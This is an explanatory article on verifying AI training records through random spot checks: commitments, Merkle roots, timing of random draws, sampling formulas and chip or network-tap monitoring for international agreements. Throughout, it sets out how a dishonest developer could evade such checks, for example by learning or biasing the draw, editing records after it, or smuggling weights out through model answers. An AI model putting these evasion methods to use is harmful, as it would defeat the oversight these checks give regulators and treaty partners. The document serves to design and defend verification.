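# Random spot checks on AI training records: commitment timing, choice of randomness and advance notice

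## Why a spot check needs the record fixed first

A random spot check of an AI training record tests a claim about a model's training without repeating all of it. The party that trained the model, called the prover, keeps a record of the work. The verifier, who has to decide whether that record is true, picks a few stretches of it at random, repeats only their computation, and checks whether the results match what the prover recorded.

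Interest in such checks comes from the prospect of limits on AI training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers both a government overseeing its own companies and states that have signed an agreement but do not trust each other. The limits might apply to the total computation used to train a model, or to the kinds of data used, such as code for cyberattacks. Watching a data centre from outside is not enough to tell whether its owner is complying, because permitted and forbidden training run on the same chips and differ at most in their code and data.

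### What a training run leaves behind

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output. In each step, the training program takes a batch of data, computes how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, and adjusts them all slightly. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small language model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which makes 18 segments.

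The training record consists of these checkpoints, the data, the order in which the program used the data, the code, and the settings. Restarting training from a checkpoint requires more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced training, also saves the running averages that the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) carries from step to step, the state of the random-number generator, and the current positions in the schedule of settings and in the data. If any of these is missing, the restarted run can diverge from the original, even though the saved weights look plausible.

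A verifier with a complete checkpoint and the listed batches can compute the next checkpoint almost mechanically, so in principle it could start at the beginning and re-run everything. But Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing for audits as all its AI developers together. Shavit adds that the prover will not want to hand over its data and weights, and that the re-run would not give the same result anyway. The results differ because the sum of a long list of rounded numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and different chips add in different orders, as Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OVIG*. Over a long run the differences build up.

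The prover can instead supply a cryptographic proof that it did each step correctly, which reveals nothing else. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, judge that these proofs are usually too slow to be practical. In the example they cite, the proof takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

### The check, step by step

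The alternative is to re-run a sample. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the method for a different purpose. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to show that it had done the training, and they wanted someone who farms training out to strangers to be able to check their work. Their prover logs the weights at regular intervals, the indices of the data in each batch, a signature of that data, and the settings. Stripped to its core, the check goes like this:

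1. The prover trains the model and reports the record.
2. The verifier selects some segments.
3. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint and runs the same steps on the same batches.
4. It measures the distance between the weights it arrives at and the weights in the record.
5. It accepts the record if that distance stays within a set tolerance for every selected segment.

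Short segments keep the arithmetic noise manageable because the verifier starts each one from a recorded checkpoint, but the tolerance still matters. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance between the re-run's result and the recorded one by how far the segment moved the weights. A good re-run scores near zero, and a forger who files the same checkpoint as both start and end scores exactly one. The limit for passing is set from re-runs of the verifier's own training. On an image classifier, where the chips' arithmetic was noisy, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One forger who stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment passed, with a score of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65. Xia and colleagues avoided this noise by forcing the arithmetic into a fixed order, and reproduced 2,100 steps to the last bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights.

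Choi and colleagues adapted the method from proving ownership of a model to overseeing how it was trained. Jia and colleagues had been concerned with forgers who want to use less compute than honest training requires. A developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use more, so Choi and colleagues require a check that holds against any feasible amount of compute. They test a record for two properties. It is faithful if running it produces the checkpoints it lists, and unique if the prover could not have found another faithful record ending in the same model. Re-running segments tests only faithfulness. For instance, a prover could claim that its random starting weights happened to equal the finished model, and re-running segments would not expose the lie. Choi and colleagues counter such tricks in other ways, including a random seed that depends on the training data.

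Several reports have since applied the idea to agreements between states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include partial re-running of declared work among their options. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe re-running the training between randomly sampled pairs of adjacent checkpoints, but say nobody yet knows which extra constraints would be enough to rule out forged records. Re-running requires a place where the verifier can run the prover's code without taking its secrets. Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, want something similar, and judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about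 five years of serious effort. In their account, a state may prove its own compliance and verify its rival's at the same time.

### Commitments and challenges

Suppose a training record has 1,000 segments and the prover faked 100 of them, meaning it never did the training it declares there. The verifier draws 29 segments at random and re-runs them, using 2.9% of the compute of the original training. If a faked segment always fails when re-run, the prover escapes only when all 29 draws are among the 900 honest segments, which happens about 4.5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also find that checking 29 segments gives at least a 95% chance of catching a run in which a tenth of the segments are faked.

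That 4.5% is the escape probability. Cryptographers call a ceiling on it soundness, meaning that the verifier accepts a dishonest prover's submission with at most a stated probability, whatever the prover submits. Completeness means that the verifier seldom rejects an honest prover. A sound check of this kind guards against large frauds, but if a prover tampers with only one of the 1,000 segments, the verifier has just a 2.9% chance of drawing it.

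The 4.5% figure is based on the assumptions that the faked segments were already in place when the draw happened and that the draw was independent of them. Ensuring that both hold requires mechanisms.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, commonly 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A prover can therefore commit to its record by publishing the hash while keeping the record private. The commitment is binding if the prover cannot later produce a different record that matches it. In practice the prover mixes a random value into the hash, as Xia and colleagues do, so that an outsider cannot test guesses about the record's contents.

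A Merkle root lets the verifier check one segment without the rest of the record, whereas checking a single hash of the whole record would take every byte. The prover hashes each segment's entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To open a segment, the prover shows its entry and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and the verifier recomputes the root. With 1,000 segments, ten neighbouring hashes are enough. This saves a lot of data, since Shavit expects a single checkpoint of a big model to take up terabytes. A 32-byte root can fix a thousand one-terabyte checkpoints, a petabyte in total.

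The challenge is the random value that determines which segments the verifier will re-run. It has to be unpredictable, meaning that nobody can learn it before the agreed moment, and unbiasable, meaning that nobody can shift its odds. A page of fair dice rolls printed last year is unbiased, but anyone who has the page can predict the challenge. If the prover may reroll a die whenever it dislikes the result, nobody can predict a single roll, but the prover largely decides the outcome.

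### The same check in the wrong order

If the prover learns the 29 segment numbers before it writes the record, it can compute those segments honestly and invent the other 971. It does not need genuine checkpoints to start from, because the verifier only checks whether the end of a segment follows from its beginning. The prover can make up a starting point, train from there, and file the result. Other tests might detect crude inventions, but the re-runs will match every time. The escape probability rises from 4.5% to 100%, even though the verifier does the same work and sees the same kind of evidence.

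Nguyen and colleagues point out a subtler case in their own design. To save storage, the prover commits one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, and after each one learns which of its segments the verifier has drawn. The total number of draws is fixed, so once the last one has appeared, the prover knows that nobody will check the remaining segments. If the 1,000 segments are split into ten epochs of 100, the chance that all 29 draws fall in the first nine epochs is again about 4.5%. A prover that fakes the tenth epoch only when this happens will rarely get the opportunity, but it runs no risk. Waiting lets it avoid the intended deterrent, which is a more than 95% chance of being caught if it fakes 100 segments without knowing the draws.

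Knowing the draw in advance is one of three ways in which the check can fail, and each calls for a different remedy.

**The prover predicts the draw.** A prover doesn't need a leak if the selection rule is predictable. Jia and colleagues had their verifier re-run the largest weight changes in each epoch, reasoning that honest changes tend to be small and that a forger's errors show up best in large ones. But the prover can apply the same rule to its own log and see which segments will be checked. In Shavit's proposal, software on the chips occasionally copies the weights from memory for inspectors to examine later. The copies have to be made at random times, because a prover that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one.

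**The prover influences the draw.** In this case the prover cannot foresee the challenge but can influence how it is generated. If it can discard an unwelcome draw and get another, a 4.5% chance of escape becomes a 90% chance after 50 tries. Physical control of the machinery can be enough to give the prover this influence. Liu and Sharma run their checks through an obfuscated program that sits beside the training job on the prover's own machines, and they assume that the prover cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be adequate for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but between rival states the whole check would depend on it.

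If the prover hasn't committed to its record, it can change the record after the draw. Suppose the draw is fair and, on average, about three of the 29 segments drawn are fakes. The prover can quickly train those three, replace the old entries, and hand over 29 genuine segments. The replacements may not fit the neighbouring segments, but the verifier can notice this only if it has drawn those too. The prover needs to commit to the training data as well as the weights. Jia and colleagues let a prover keep its data private until the verifier asks for it, but require a signature of the data in the original log. Otherwise, a prover could file a false log and later construct a dataset that makes the log pass the check.

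Su and colleagues therefore list binding commitments and unpredictable selection as separate assumptions. A spot check needs both, because it fails if the prover can still edit the record after the draw or already knew the random numbers when committing to it. The experiments so far have concentrated on re-running segments, and neither of the two described here tested an attack on the draw. Nguyen and colleagues drew all their segments at the start of each run and did not build the planned ledger of commitments. This made no difference to the forgeries they tried, which did not exploit knowledge of the draw. Xia and colleagues specify a public source of random numbers in their design, but their prototype generates its own locally after the prover has sealed the record.

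## Committing the training record before the draw

After seeing the draw, the prover can still choose anything the commitment left out, and it will choose whatever makes the re-run match the record. The commitment therefore has to cover each segment's inputs and recorded result, the links between segments, and the link from the last segment to the model the prover actually uses.

### What the commitment must cover

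| Left out of the commitment | What the prover can then do |
| --- | --- |
| Starting weights of the run | Report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's result |
| Optimizer state | Fill in running averages that steer the re-run towards a false end point |
| Batch order | Search the dataset for batches that make a faked segment fit |
| Code | Supply a program that produces the recorded result without the declared training |
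| Settings | Set the learning rate to zero, so that a segment with identical start and end weights passes |
| End weights of each segment | Train the segment after the draw and file whatever comes out |
| Link from each segment to the next | Do undeclared training between two declared segments |
| Link from the last segment to the deployed model | Hand over a flawless record of some other model |

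The first cheat matters most when an agreement limits the total computation behind a model, because a developer could split one long run that would break the limit into ten short runs that each stay under it. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run must start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can then generate the same weights itself.

The optimizer state is easy to forget, but leaving it out of the commitment gives the prover a lot of freedom. Adam, a widely used optimizer, moves each weight in each step by roughly η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients (the computed directions of change), and v is a running average of their squares. At the start of a segment, m and v already hold values from earlier steps. A prover that can choose these two values for every weight after the draw can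 use them to push the weight towards the end value it has already filed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore commit the optimizer state together with the weights, the batch order and the state of any random alterations to the data.

A prover who commits to a hash of the code could still store forbidden text inside the training program and commit to a dataset that looks clean. Liu and Sharma prevent this by limiting the length of the update program, so that any substantial information has to enter through the data.

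Re-running segments cannot reveal changes made to the model between them. Suppose the prover records all 1,000 segments honestly, but trains the model on forbidden data after segment 412 and files the altered weights as the start of segment 413. Every re-run will match, whichever segments the verifier draws. The verifier can catch this by comparing the hash of each segment's end state with the hash of the next segment's starting state. The two hashes should be identical, because they describe the same saved file and no re-run has added noise. The hashes for 1,000 segments take up about 64 kilobytes, so the verifier can check all 999 boundaries instead of a sample.

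Liu and Sharma compare weights and optimizer state in this way at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang describe a similar chain from the first weights to the last in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. At the end of the chain, the verifier has to hash the deployed weights and find that hash in the record. If the developer has fine-tuned the model since, the record needs segments for that training too.

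### Before, during or after training

Before training starts, the prover can commit to everything except the weights that training will produce. Shavit suggests hashing the settings and the batches at this point. The prover does not yet know how the weights will change during training, so it cannot devise a false plan that would produce the same weights. The method is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model often generates its own training data during training.

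In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. An auditor then picks random items from the dataset, and the trainer must run one real training step on them and prove the result. The proof shows that the specification describes a working program, but it covers only the first step. The trainer can also commit to a ceiling, such as a maximum amount of computation. The proof for each later step then adds to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the ceiling.

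Developers seldom know their final settings in advance. Nguyen and colleagues designed their system for checking scientific results, and it lets a researcher experiment without keeping any record. The researcher fixes a full description of a run only once it is ready for verification, and then trains under that description. If the checks were enforcing a limit on computing, this would be a loophole, because the unrecorded experiments use computing too.

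Commitments during training show that each part of the record existed by a certain time. If a run of 1,000 segments takes 100 days, each segment takes 2.4 hours. A prover that must commit after every segment therefore has a few hours to invent one, whereas committing only at the end leaves more than three months to rewrite the first segment. Nguyen and colleagues' per-epoch commitments also cut storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would take, because the prover can delete segments the verifier has not drawn.

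Su and colleagues use a single commitment at the end. The training provider posts hashes of the final model and the saved states, and only then does the protocol pick the stretches to audit. This order prevents edits after the draw, but it doesn't stop the provider from forging the record before committing to it. Once training is finished, the provider can spend months constructing a plausible history that leads to the final weights and omits the forbidden data. Shavit sets out what a protocol would have to achieve to make such a forgery impractical, but leaves finding a provably secure one to future work.

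Early commitments do not fully solve this problem either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that if the trainer produces every hash itself, it can commit on time to a consistent record of computations that never took place on the declared machines. An independent witness would make this harder. One design puts the witness in the chip, another on the network cable, and a third in a program that runs beside the training job.

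### Snapshots logged by the chips

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the weights at random times, sends each copy to the prover's storage and computes a hash of it. Developers spread large models over many chips, so each copy contains only part of the weights.

The firmware can store the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, for an inspector to read later. This suits data centres without outside connections. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server the verifier trusts, and stay frozen until the server confirms receipt. The verifier then has its own record of when the hash arrived, and the prover cannot withhold the hash without stopping the chip.

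Later the verifier presents the hash and asks for the slice of weights that matches it, along with a training record that leads to that slice. The prover did not choose the moment of the snapshot, so it has to account for whatever the chip was doing at the time. It also has to keep records of its small runs, because a single slice does not show the size of the run it came from.

The snapshots can be rare. In Shavit's example, each chip takes one every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. If the prover owns 100,000 chips, inspecting about 770 of them a year would give a 90% chance of catching one that took part in a forbidden run on the scale of 10²⁵ operations.

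All this depends on firmware in a chip in the prover's own building. Shavit accepts that a prover with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage that most such attacks leave. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Chips used for training also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Some chips would therefore be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

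### Hashes from the network cable

A tap on the cable requires no changes to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of the traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any electronics, gives the prover a copy of this stream, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the fibre carries nothing else.

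In the system described in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, each side records the arrival times with its own clock. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information. The verifier later selects some of the hashes, and the prover brings the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside its own facility. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the prover fails the check. If the data match but re-running the computation gives a different result, an investigation follows, since the cause might be a technical fault.

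This requires a lot of storage. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips that answers users' requests at full speed, and assume one hash for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model generates. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes, and the prover would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of original data. Hard drives for the prover's data would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

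They regard these figures as upper bounds, because one hash can cover many packets. Hashing more packets together also protects the prover's secrets. A verifier could work out a single token from its hash by trying all 200,000 or so possibilities, but could not do this for a hundred packets hashed together.

These estimates are for answering users, but most training traffic passes between chips inside the data centre and never reaches the outer cable. Cankaya sees two options: draw the monitored boundary around the entire training cluster, or tap the internal links, which carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it.

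Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose to tap the internal links, hashing the messages between servers during training. If the trainer fixes all the relevant software settings, these messages are fully determined by the inputs to each step, so the trainer can reproduce them when challenged. The tap misses traffic between chips in the same server. Matching the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the computation is also an open problem.

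Neither group has built its hardware yet. Even with taps, someone could hide messages in the model's answers, because re-running the model does not always reproduce exactly the same text. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips this way in under three days.

### A signed tape of every step

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, commits at every update of the weights. A program that runs beside the training job writes a sequence of records, which they call a tape. For each update it does the following:

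1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
3. Only then does it determine whether to check this update. If so, it repeats the update and compares the results.
4. It signs each record together with the hash of the one before, so that changing an old record would break every later link.

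The program uses each signing key for only one record. It derives the next key from the current one with a one-way function, then deletes the current one. Someone who steals the key at step 5,000 therefore cannot use it to sign a new version of the record from step 4,000.

Saving all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program computes a fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves this result intact must alter more than a few weights, which makes it easier to catch when the program repeats an update and compares individual weights.

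The system was tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of updates checked, training a model with about 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, the system caught nearly every attempt to swap enough training data to poison a model. The largest models today have hundreds of times as many weights, and nobody has measured the overhead at that scale.

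The tape is only as trustworthy as the program that writes it. In the theoretical version, that program runs inside a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The low overhead was measured on a different version, whose guarantee is weaker because it depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the obfuscated program.

### Showing that the commitment came first

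A hash doesn't show when it was made, so the two sides need other evidence that it existed before the draw. The simplest approach is for the prover to send the Merkle root to the verifier in advance, so that the verifier knows the record was fixed in time. But other countries can't tell that this happened, and the verifier could later deny having received the root or claim to have received a different one.

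To protect the prover against this, the verifier signs the root and its time of arrival, and the prover keeps the signature as a receipt. The chips in Shavit's proposal wait for such a receipt before they resume work. If hashes are sent in a continuous stream, the prover might also drop some before they reach the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps sign a running Merkle root of everything they have sent, which would reveal any missing hashes.

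A public timestamp can convince outsiders that the prover committed to the record before the draw. The prover can submit the root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time, or publish it on a ledger that many parties copy. Nguyen and colleagues use a ledger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor sign the end of the hash chain before opening the random seed that selects what to check. The signature shows that the auditor accepted this chain, and no other, before the selection.

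The gap between the commitment and the draw should also be longer than any plausible clock error or message delay. If the root is due at noon and the random value appears at noon, a slow clock or a delayed message can start a dispute over which came first. Suppose instead that the prover delivers the root for its 1,000 segments at noon on 1 March, and the verifier's receipt names a random value that will appear at noon on 2 March. Even if the two sides disagree by an hour about when the root arrived, they will agree that it arrived before the random value appeared.

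Another reason to leave an interval between the commitment and the draw is that a public blockchain sometimes discards its newest blocks in favour of a competing version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing segments with the hash of the next block after the commitment. If recent blocks are discarded, the commitment might end up in a later block, or the same commitment might receive a new draw. Filecoin, a network that pays its members to store files, builds a wait into its rules. A storage provider posts a commitment to its encoded copy of the data, and its proof must then answer a challenge based on randomness that the chain produces only after a set number of further rounds.

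The wait only helps if the random value does not yet exist. If someone already holds it, a longer wait gives the prover more time to steal it. The prover must also keep every checkpoint until the draw. In the example with 1,000 checkpoints of a terabyte each, that means storing a petabyte for another day, which is a small burden after months of training.

### One commitment per obligation

Everything so far assumes that the prover has committed to one record. Suppose it may register ten candidate records for the same training run and choose which one to defend after the draw. It puts the 100 faked segments in a different tenth of each record. Building ten versions takes extra computing, but a prover with something to hide may be willing to do it. A single fair draw of 29 segments then misses at least one of the ten tenths about 39% of the time, and the prover presents a record whose faked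 segments were not drawn. With only one record, the prover would avoid detection 4.5% of the time.

Drawing separately for each candidate barely helps, because the prover then has ten independent 4.5% chances, which give about a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing retries without penalty after a failed check has the same effect.

The rule is therefore one commitment per obligation. An obligation is whatever the agreement requires the prover to account for, such as one training run or one cluster's work in one month. The prover may not replace the record after the draw, and a failed or abandoned check counts against the prover.

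Existing systems implement parts of this rule. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, a researcher whose run fails can post another, but the ledger keeps every attempt and its verdict, so a reader can see, for example, that an accepted run followed nineteen rejections. That may be enough in science, where people have honest reasons to try again, but in an arms-control setting the verifier would have to treat the rejections themselves as evidence.

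Liu and Sharma allow one attempt for each single-use number that identifies a run, and reject any run that the trainer aborts. A trainer could still start over with a new number, but Liu and Sharma consider this impractical because they estimate that, with 1% of updates checked, it would take about 100 full training runs to pass. The number of runs needed depends on how many updates are false. If every check of a false update exposes it, a run with 100 false updates passes about 37% of the time, so three runs would usually be enough. With 1,000 false updates, the trainer would need more than 20,000 runs on average.

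Honest provers also need a way to deal with crashes and mistakes. Large training runs often stop and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and the record can include the abandoned stretch as a branch that the verifier may draw like any other part of the run. If the prover finds an error before the draw, it can file a correction, as long as the old root stays on file and the waiting interval starts again.

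## How many segments to check and how to draw them

Once the prover can no longer change its record, the verifier must decide how many segments to re-run. That number depends mainly on how much faking the verifier wants to catch, and much less on the record's length.

### The sampling formula

Suppose F of the N segments are fake and the verifier draws k different segments. The first draw misses the fakes with probability (N − F)/N. If it does, one honest segment has left the pool, so the second draw misses with probability (N − F − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The prover escapes only if all k draws miss:

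escape probability = (N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − F − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

The first factor equals 1 − s, where s = F/N is the faked share of the record. Every later factor is slightly smaller, so the product is at most (1 − s)^k. With 1,000 segments, 100 fakes and 29 draws, the bound is 4.7% and the exact product is 4.5%.

If a fraction s of the segments is fake, a verifier who draws k segments at random needs (1 − s)^k ≤ 0.05 to catch the cheat at least 95% of the time. That means k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s), or roughly 3/s. This number doesn't depend on the length of the record, so if a tenth of the segments are fake, 29 draws are enough for a thousand segments or a million.

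| Faked share | Draws that suffice for a record of any length | Draws needed with exactly 1,000 segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 57 |
| 1% | 299 | 258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 |

The bound overstates the number of draws needed when the sample is a large part of the record, because it ignores that the pool shrinks with each draw. In the last row, only one of the 1,000 segments is fake. Checking k segments finds it with probability k/1,000, so a 95% chance requires re-running 95% of the training. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a limit on total computation, since a prover can only exceed the limit by a lot if it fakes a lot of segments, but a poor way to find one short stretch in which the prover planted a backdoor.

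Shorter segments reduce how much training the verifier has to re-run. If the same training run had only 20 segments, two of them fake, the verifier would have to re-run 16 of them for a 95% chance of catching at least one fake. With 1,000 segments and the same share of fakes, it re-runs 2.9% of the training, but the prover has to save fifty times as many checkpoints.

The formula assumes that a fake segment always fails when the verifier re-runs it. If it fails only with probability c, the bound becomes (1 − cs)^k. When c is one half, the prover can escape detection in 29 draws up to 23% of the time, and the verifier needs 59 draws to bring that back below 5%. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) work through a case in which five verifiers vote on each segment and c depends on how many of them are honest. A fake fails the vote half the time if all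 five are honest, but only one time in eight if two collude with the prover, which quadruples the number of checks needed.

### The formula tested on small models

Nguyen and colleagues compared the bound with experiments on three kinds of network, each with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One picked out signals in particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one learned to reproduce handwritten digits. The dishonest trainers used three attacks, each at strengths of 10%, 30% and 50%:

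- They flipped the sign of that share of the gradient entries in every step.
- They corrupted that share of the training examples.
- They skipped that share of the training, at the end of the run, and filed the last genuine checkpoint for everything they had skipped.

The verifier drew ten segments of 50 steps from each run. Flipped signs and corrupted examples affect the whole run, so every segment drawn from those runs failed the check. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on runs of 1,000 segments, five of the six attacks also spoiled every segment, and the verifier caught them even when it checked only one.

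Skipped training is harder to catch because most of the record is genuine. With ten draws, under the bound, at most 35% of runs should pass when the trainer skips 10% of the work, 3% when it skips 30%, and 0.1% when it skips half. The measured pass rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero.

The 49% came from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 runs passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced each pass and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten draws had landed on a fake segment. The formula predicts this in about 30% of runs, but it happened in 47%. Luck alone would produce that many misses in about 1.4% of such batches. Because the experiment had nine batches, one unusual result is weak evidence against the formula.

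The remaining run is more worrying because it passed even though the verifier drew the segment in which its trainer had stopped after 35 of 50 steps. The tolerance was loose because the verifier had set it at ten times the largest error in re-runs of its own training. If other segments behaved like this one, a prover could stop after 35 steps in every segment, skip 30% of the work and still pass, no matter how many segments the verifier drew. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who adapt to the tolerance in this way.

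Repeating a check helps little when the tolerance is too loose. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, checked a language model's recorded answers by repeating each question and measuring how far the new answers were from the recorded one. Confident false answers passed in 26 of 29 trials with one repeat and in 27 of 29 with five. More repeats measure the distance more precisely, but a forgery within the tolerance still passes. Setting the tolerance separately for each question, based on the scatter among the five repeats, caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of 15 honest ones. With only three repeats, the same rule rejected three of the 15. Alimoğlu compared texts, not weights, but the reasoning carries over to training. A verifier with a loose tolerance should reduce the noise, for example by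 fixing the order of the arithmetic as Xia and colleagues did, before considering drawing more segments.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect forgeries without re-running any segments. They trained a detector on gradient statistics, which the prover reports for every step. A forger can copy these from its own genuine training, and no detector they tried did much better than chance at telling such runs from honest ones. Re-running ten segments exposed most of the larger forgeries and took less than 1.5 seconds. The complete procedure still required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mostly because the verifier first trained a model of its own to calibrate the checks. For a large commercial model, a verifier would need a way to set the tolerance with less computation.

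### When the prover sees the draws one epoch at a time

In Nguyen and colleagues' design, a prover that has seen the last of the 29 draws can safely fake the rest of its run. Seeing earlier draws also helps the prover. If 20 of the 29 fall in the first half of the run, it knows that only nine remain for the last 500 segments. If it then fakes 100 of those segments, it escapes detection about 13% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a prover that has to place the same number of fakes without seeing any draws.

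Mathematicians have studied this problem in inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may gain by breaking the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, and an inspected party that can count the visits. In the version where the inspector commits in advance to the probabilities of its visits, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as any visits remain, then breaks them in every remaining period where it gains by doing so.

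Hiding whether an inspection has happened helps the inspector. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a year with one surprise inspection and a thorough one at the end, assuming that inspections make no errors. If the inspected party can see whether the surprise inspection has happened yet, the penalty needed to deter cheating is at least half the gain from a full year of undetected cheating. If it can't see this, a penalty of about 37% of that gain is enough.

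A verifier could hide every draw until the prover has committed to the whole record, but the prover would then have to store every checkpoint until the end. Nguyen and colleagues propose keeping storage low by drawing after each epoch, giving every segment in it the same independent chance of a check, for example 2.9%. Earlier draws then reveal nothing about later ones, so the last segment is as risky to fake as the first. Von Stengel similarly suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections and leave the rest to a public random device.

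The disadvantage is an uncertain workload. Giving each of 1,000 segments a 2.9% chance of being checked results in 29 checks on average, but the number will usually be between about 18 and 40. With 100 fakes, the escape probability is 0.971^100, or 5.3%, slightly worse than with exactly 29 draws. Raising each segment's chance of being checked to 3% lowers the escape probability to 4.8%.

If the verifier needs a fixed workload, it can draw a fixed number of segments from each epoch instead. With three draws from each of ten epochs, the prover's best strategy is to spread its 100 fakes evenly, which escapes detection 4.1% of the time. Knowing the quota doesn't help the prover, because the quota is the same for every epoch.

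### When the draw is only partly random

A draw can also fail if someone can choose among several results. Let q be the probability that the prover escapes detection in one honest draw. If a party that favours the prover can look at m independent draws and pick one, the prover is caught only if all m draws would catch it. This happens with probability (1 − q)^m, so the prover escapes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m.

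If the escape probability q is 4.5% for a single draw, a choice between two draws raises it to about 9%. A choice among ten raises it to 37%, and a choice among a hundred raises it to 99%.

The verifier can compensate with a larger sample if it knows how large m might be. When a tenth of the record is fake, every doubling of m requires about seven more draws. Keeping the escape probability below 5% takes 72 draws if the prover has 100 choices and 160 draws, or 16% of the example record, if it has a million. If the prover can dictate the draw, no sample short of the whole record helps.

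The prover may also know that the verifier will not check certain segments, perhaps because their checkpoints are in a building that inspectors cannot enter. It will put its fakes in those segments first. If it knows of ten such segments, the other 90 fakes have to go into the remaining 990, and it escapes detection 6% of the time. If it knows of 50, it escapes 20% of the time, and if it knows of 100, it always escapes. Learning part of the draw has a similar effect. A prover that finds out 15 of the 29 numbers drawn can keep its fakes out of those segments, and checks on the other 14 will miss every fake about 22% of the time.

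### From random bits to segment numbers

Sources of randomness usually produce a string of bits, which the two sides have to convert into segment numbers. An obvious but slightly unfair method is to read some of the bits as a number, divide it by 1,000 and use the remainder. Ten bits give a number from 0 to 1,023, so the remainders 0 to 23 can each arise in two ways and the others in only one, a flaw programmers call modulo bias. A prover that keeps its fakes out of the first 24 segments raises its escape probability from 4.5% to about 4.9%.

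With too few bits the same method fails completely. Eight bits give only the numbers 0 to 255, so segments 256 to 999 never come up, and the prover can fake any of them without risk. Using far more bits than necessary makes the bias negligible. Rejection sampling removes it altogether by skipping numbers that are out of range. For the example record, the rule could be:

1. Number the segments from 0 to 999 in the order of the commitment.
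2. Hash the challenge together with a counter that starts at zero, and cut the 256-bit result into 25 blocks of ten bits, ignoring the last six bits.
3. Read each block as a number. Skip it if it is 1,000 or more, or if it has already come up.
4. Increase the counter and repeat until there are 29 different numbers.

Anyone who knows the challenge can repeat this calculation and get the same 29 segments. Zhao and colleagues use this when several verifiers check the same run. Each verifier contributes a random number, and all of them derive the same list of segments from the combined numbers.

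The challenge also has to be long enough. There are about 2^186 ways to choose 29 segments from 1,000, but a ten-bit challenge can produce only 1,024 of them. A prover could list all 1,024 selections before writing its record and look for a set of 100 segments that unusually few selections draw from. A 256-bit challenge has far too many possible values to list.

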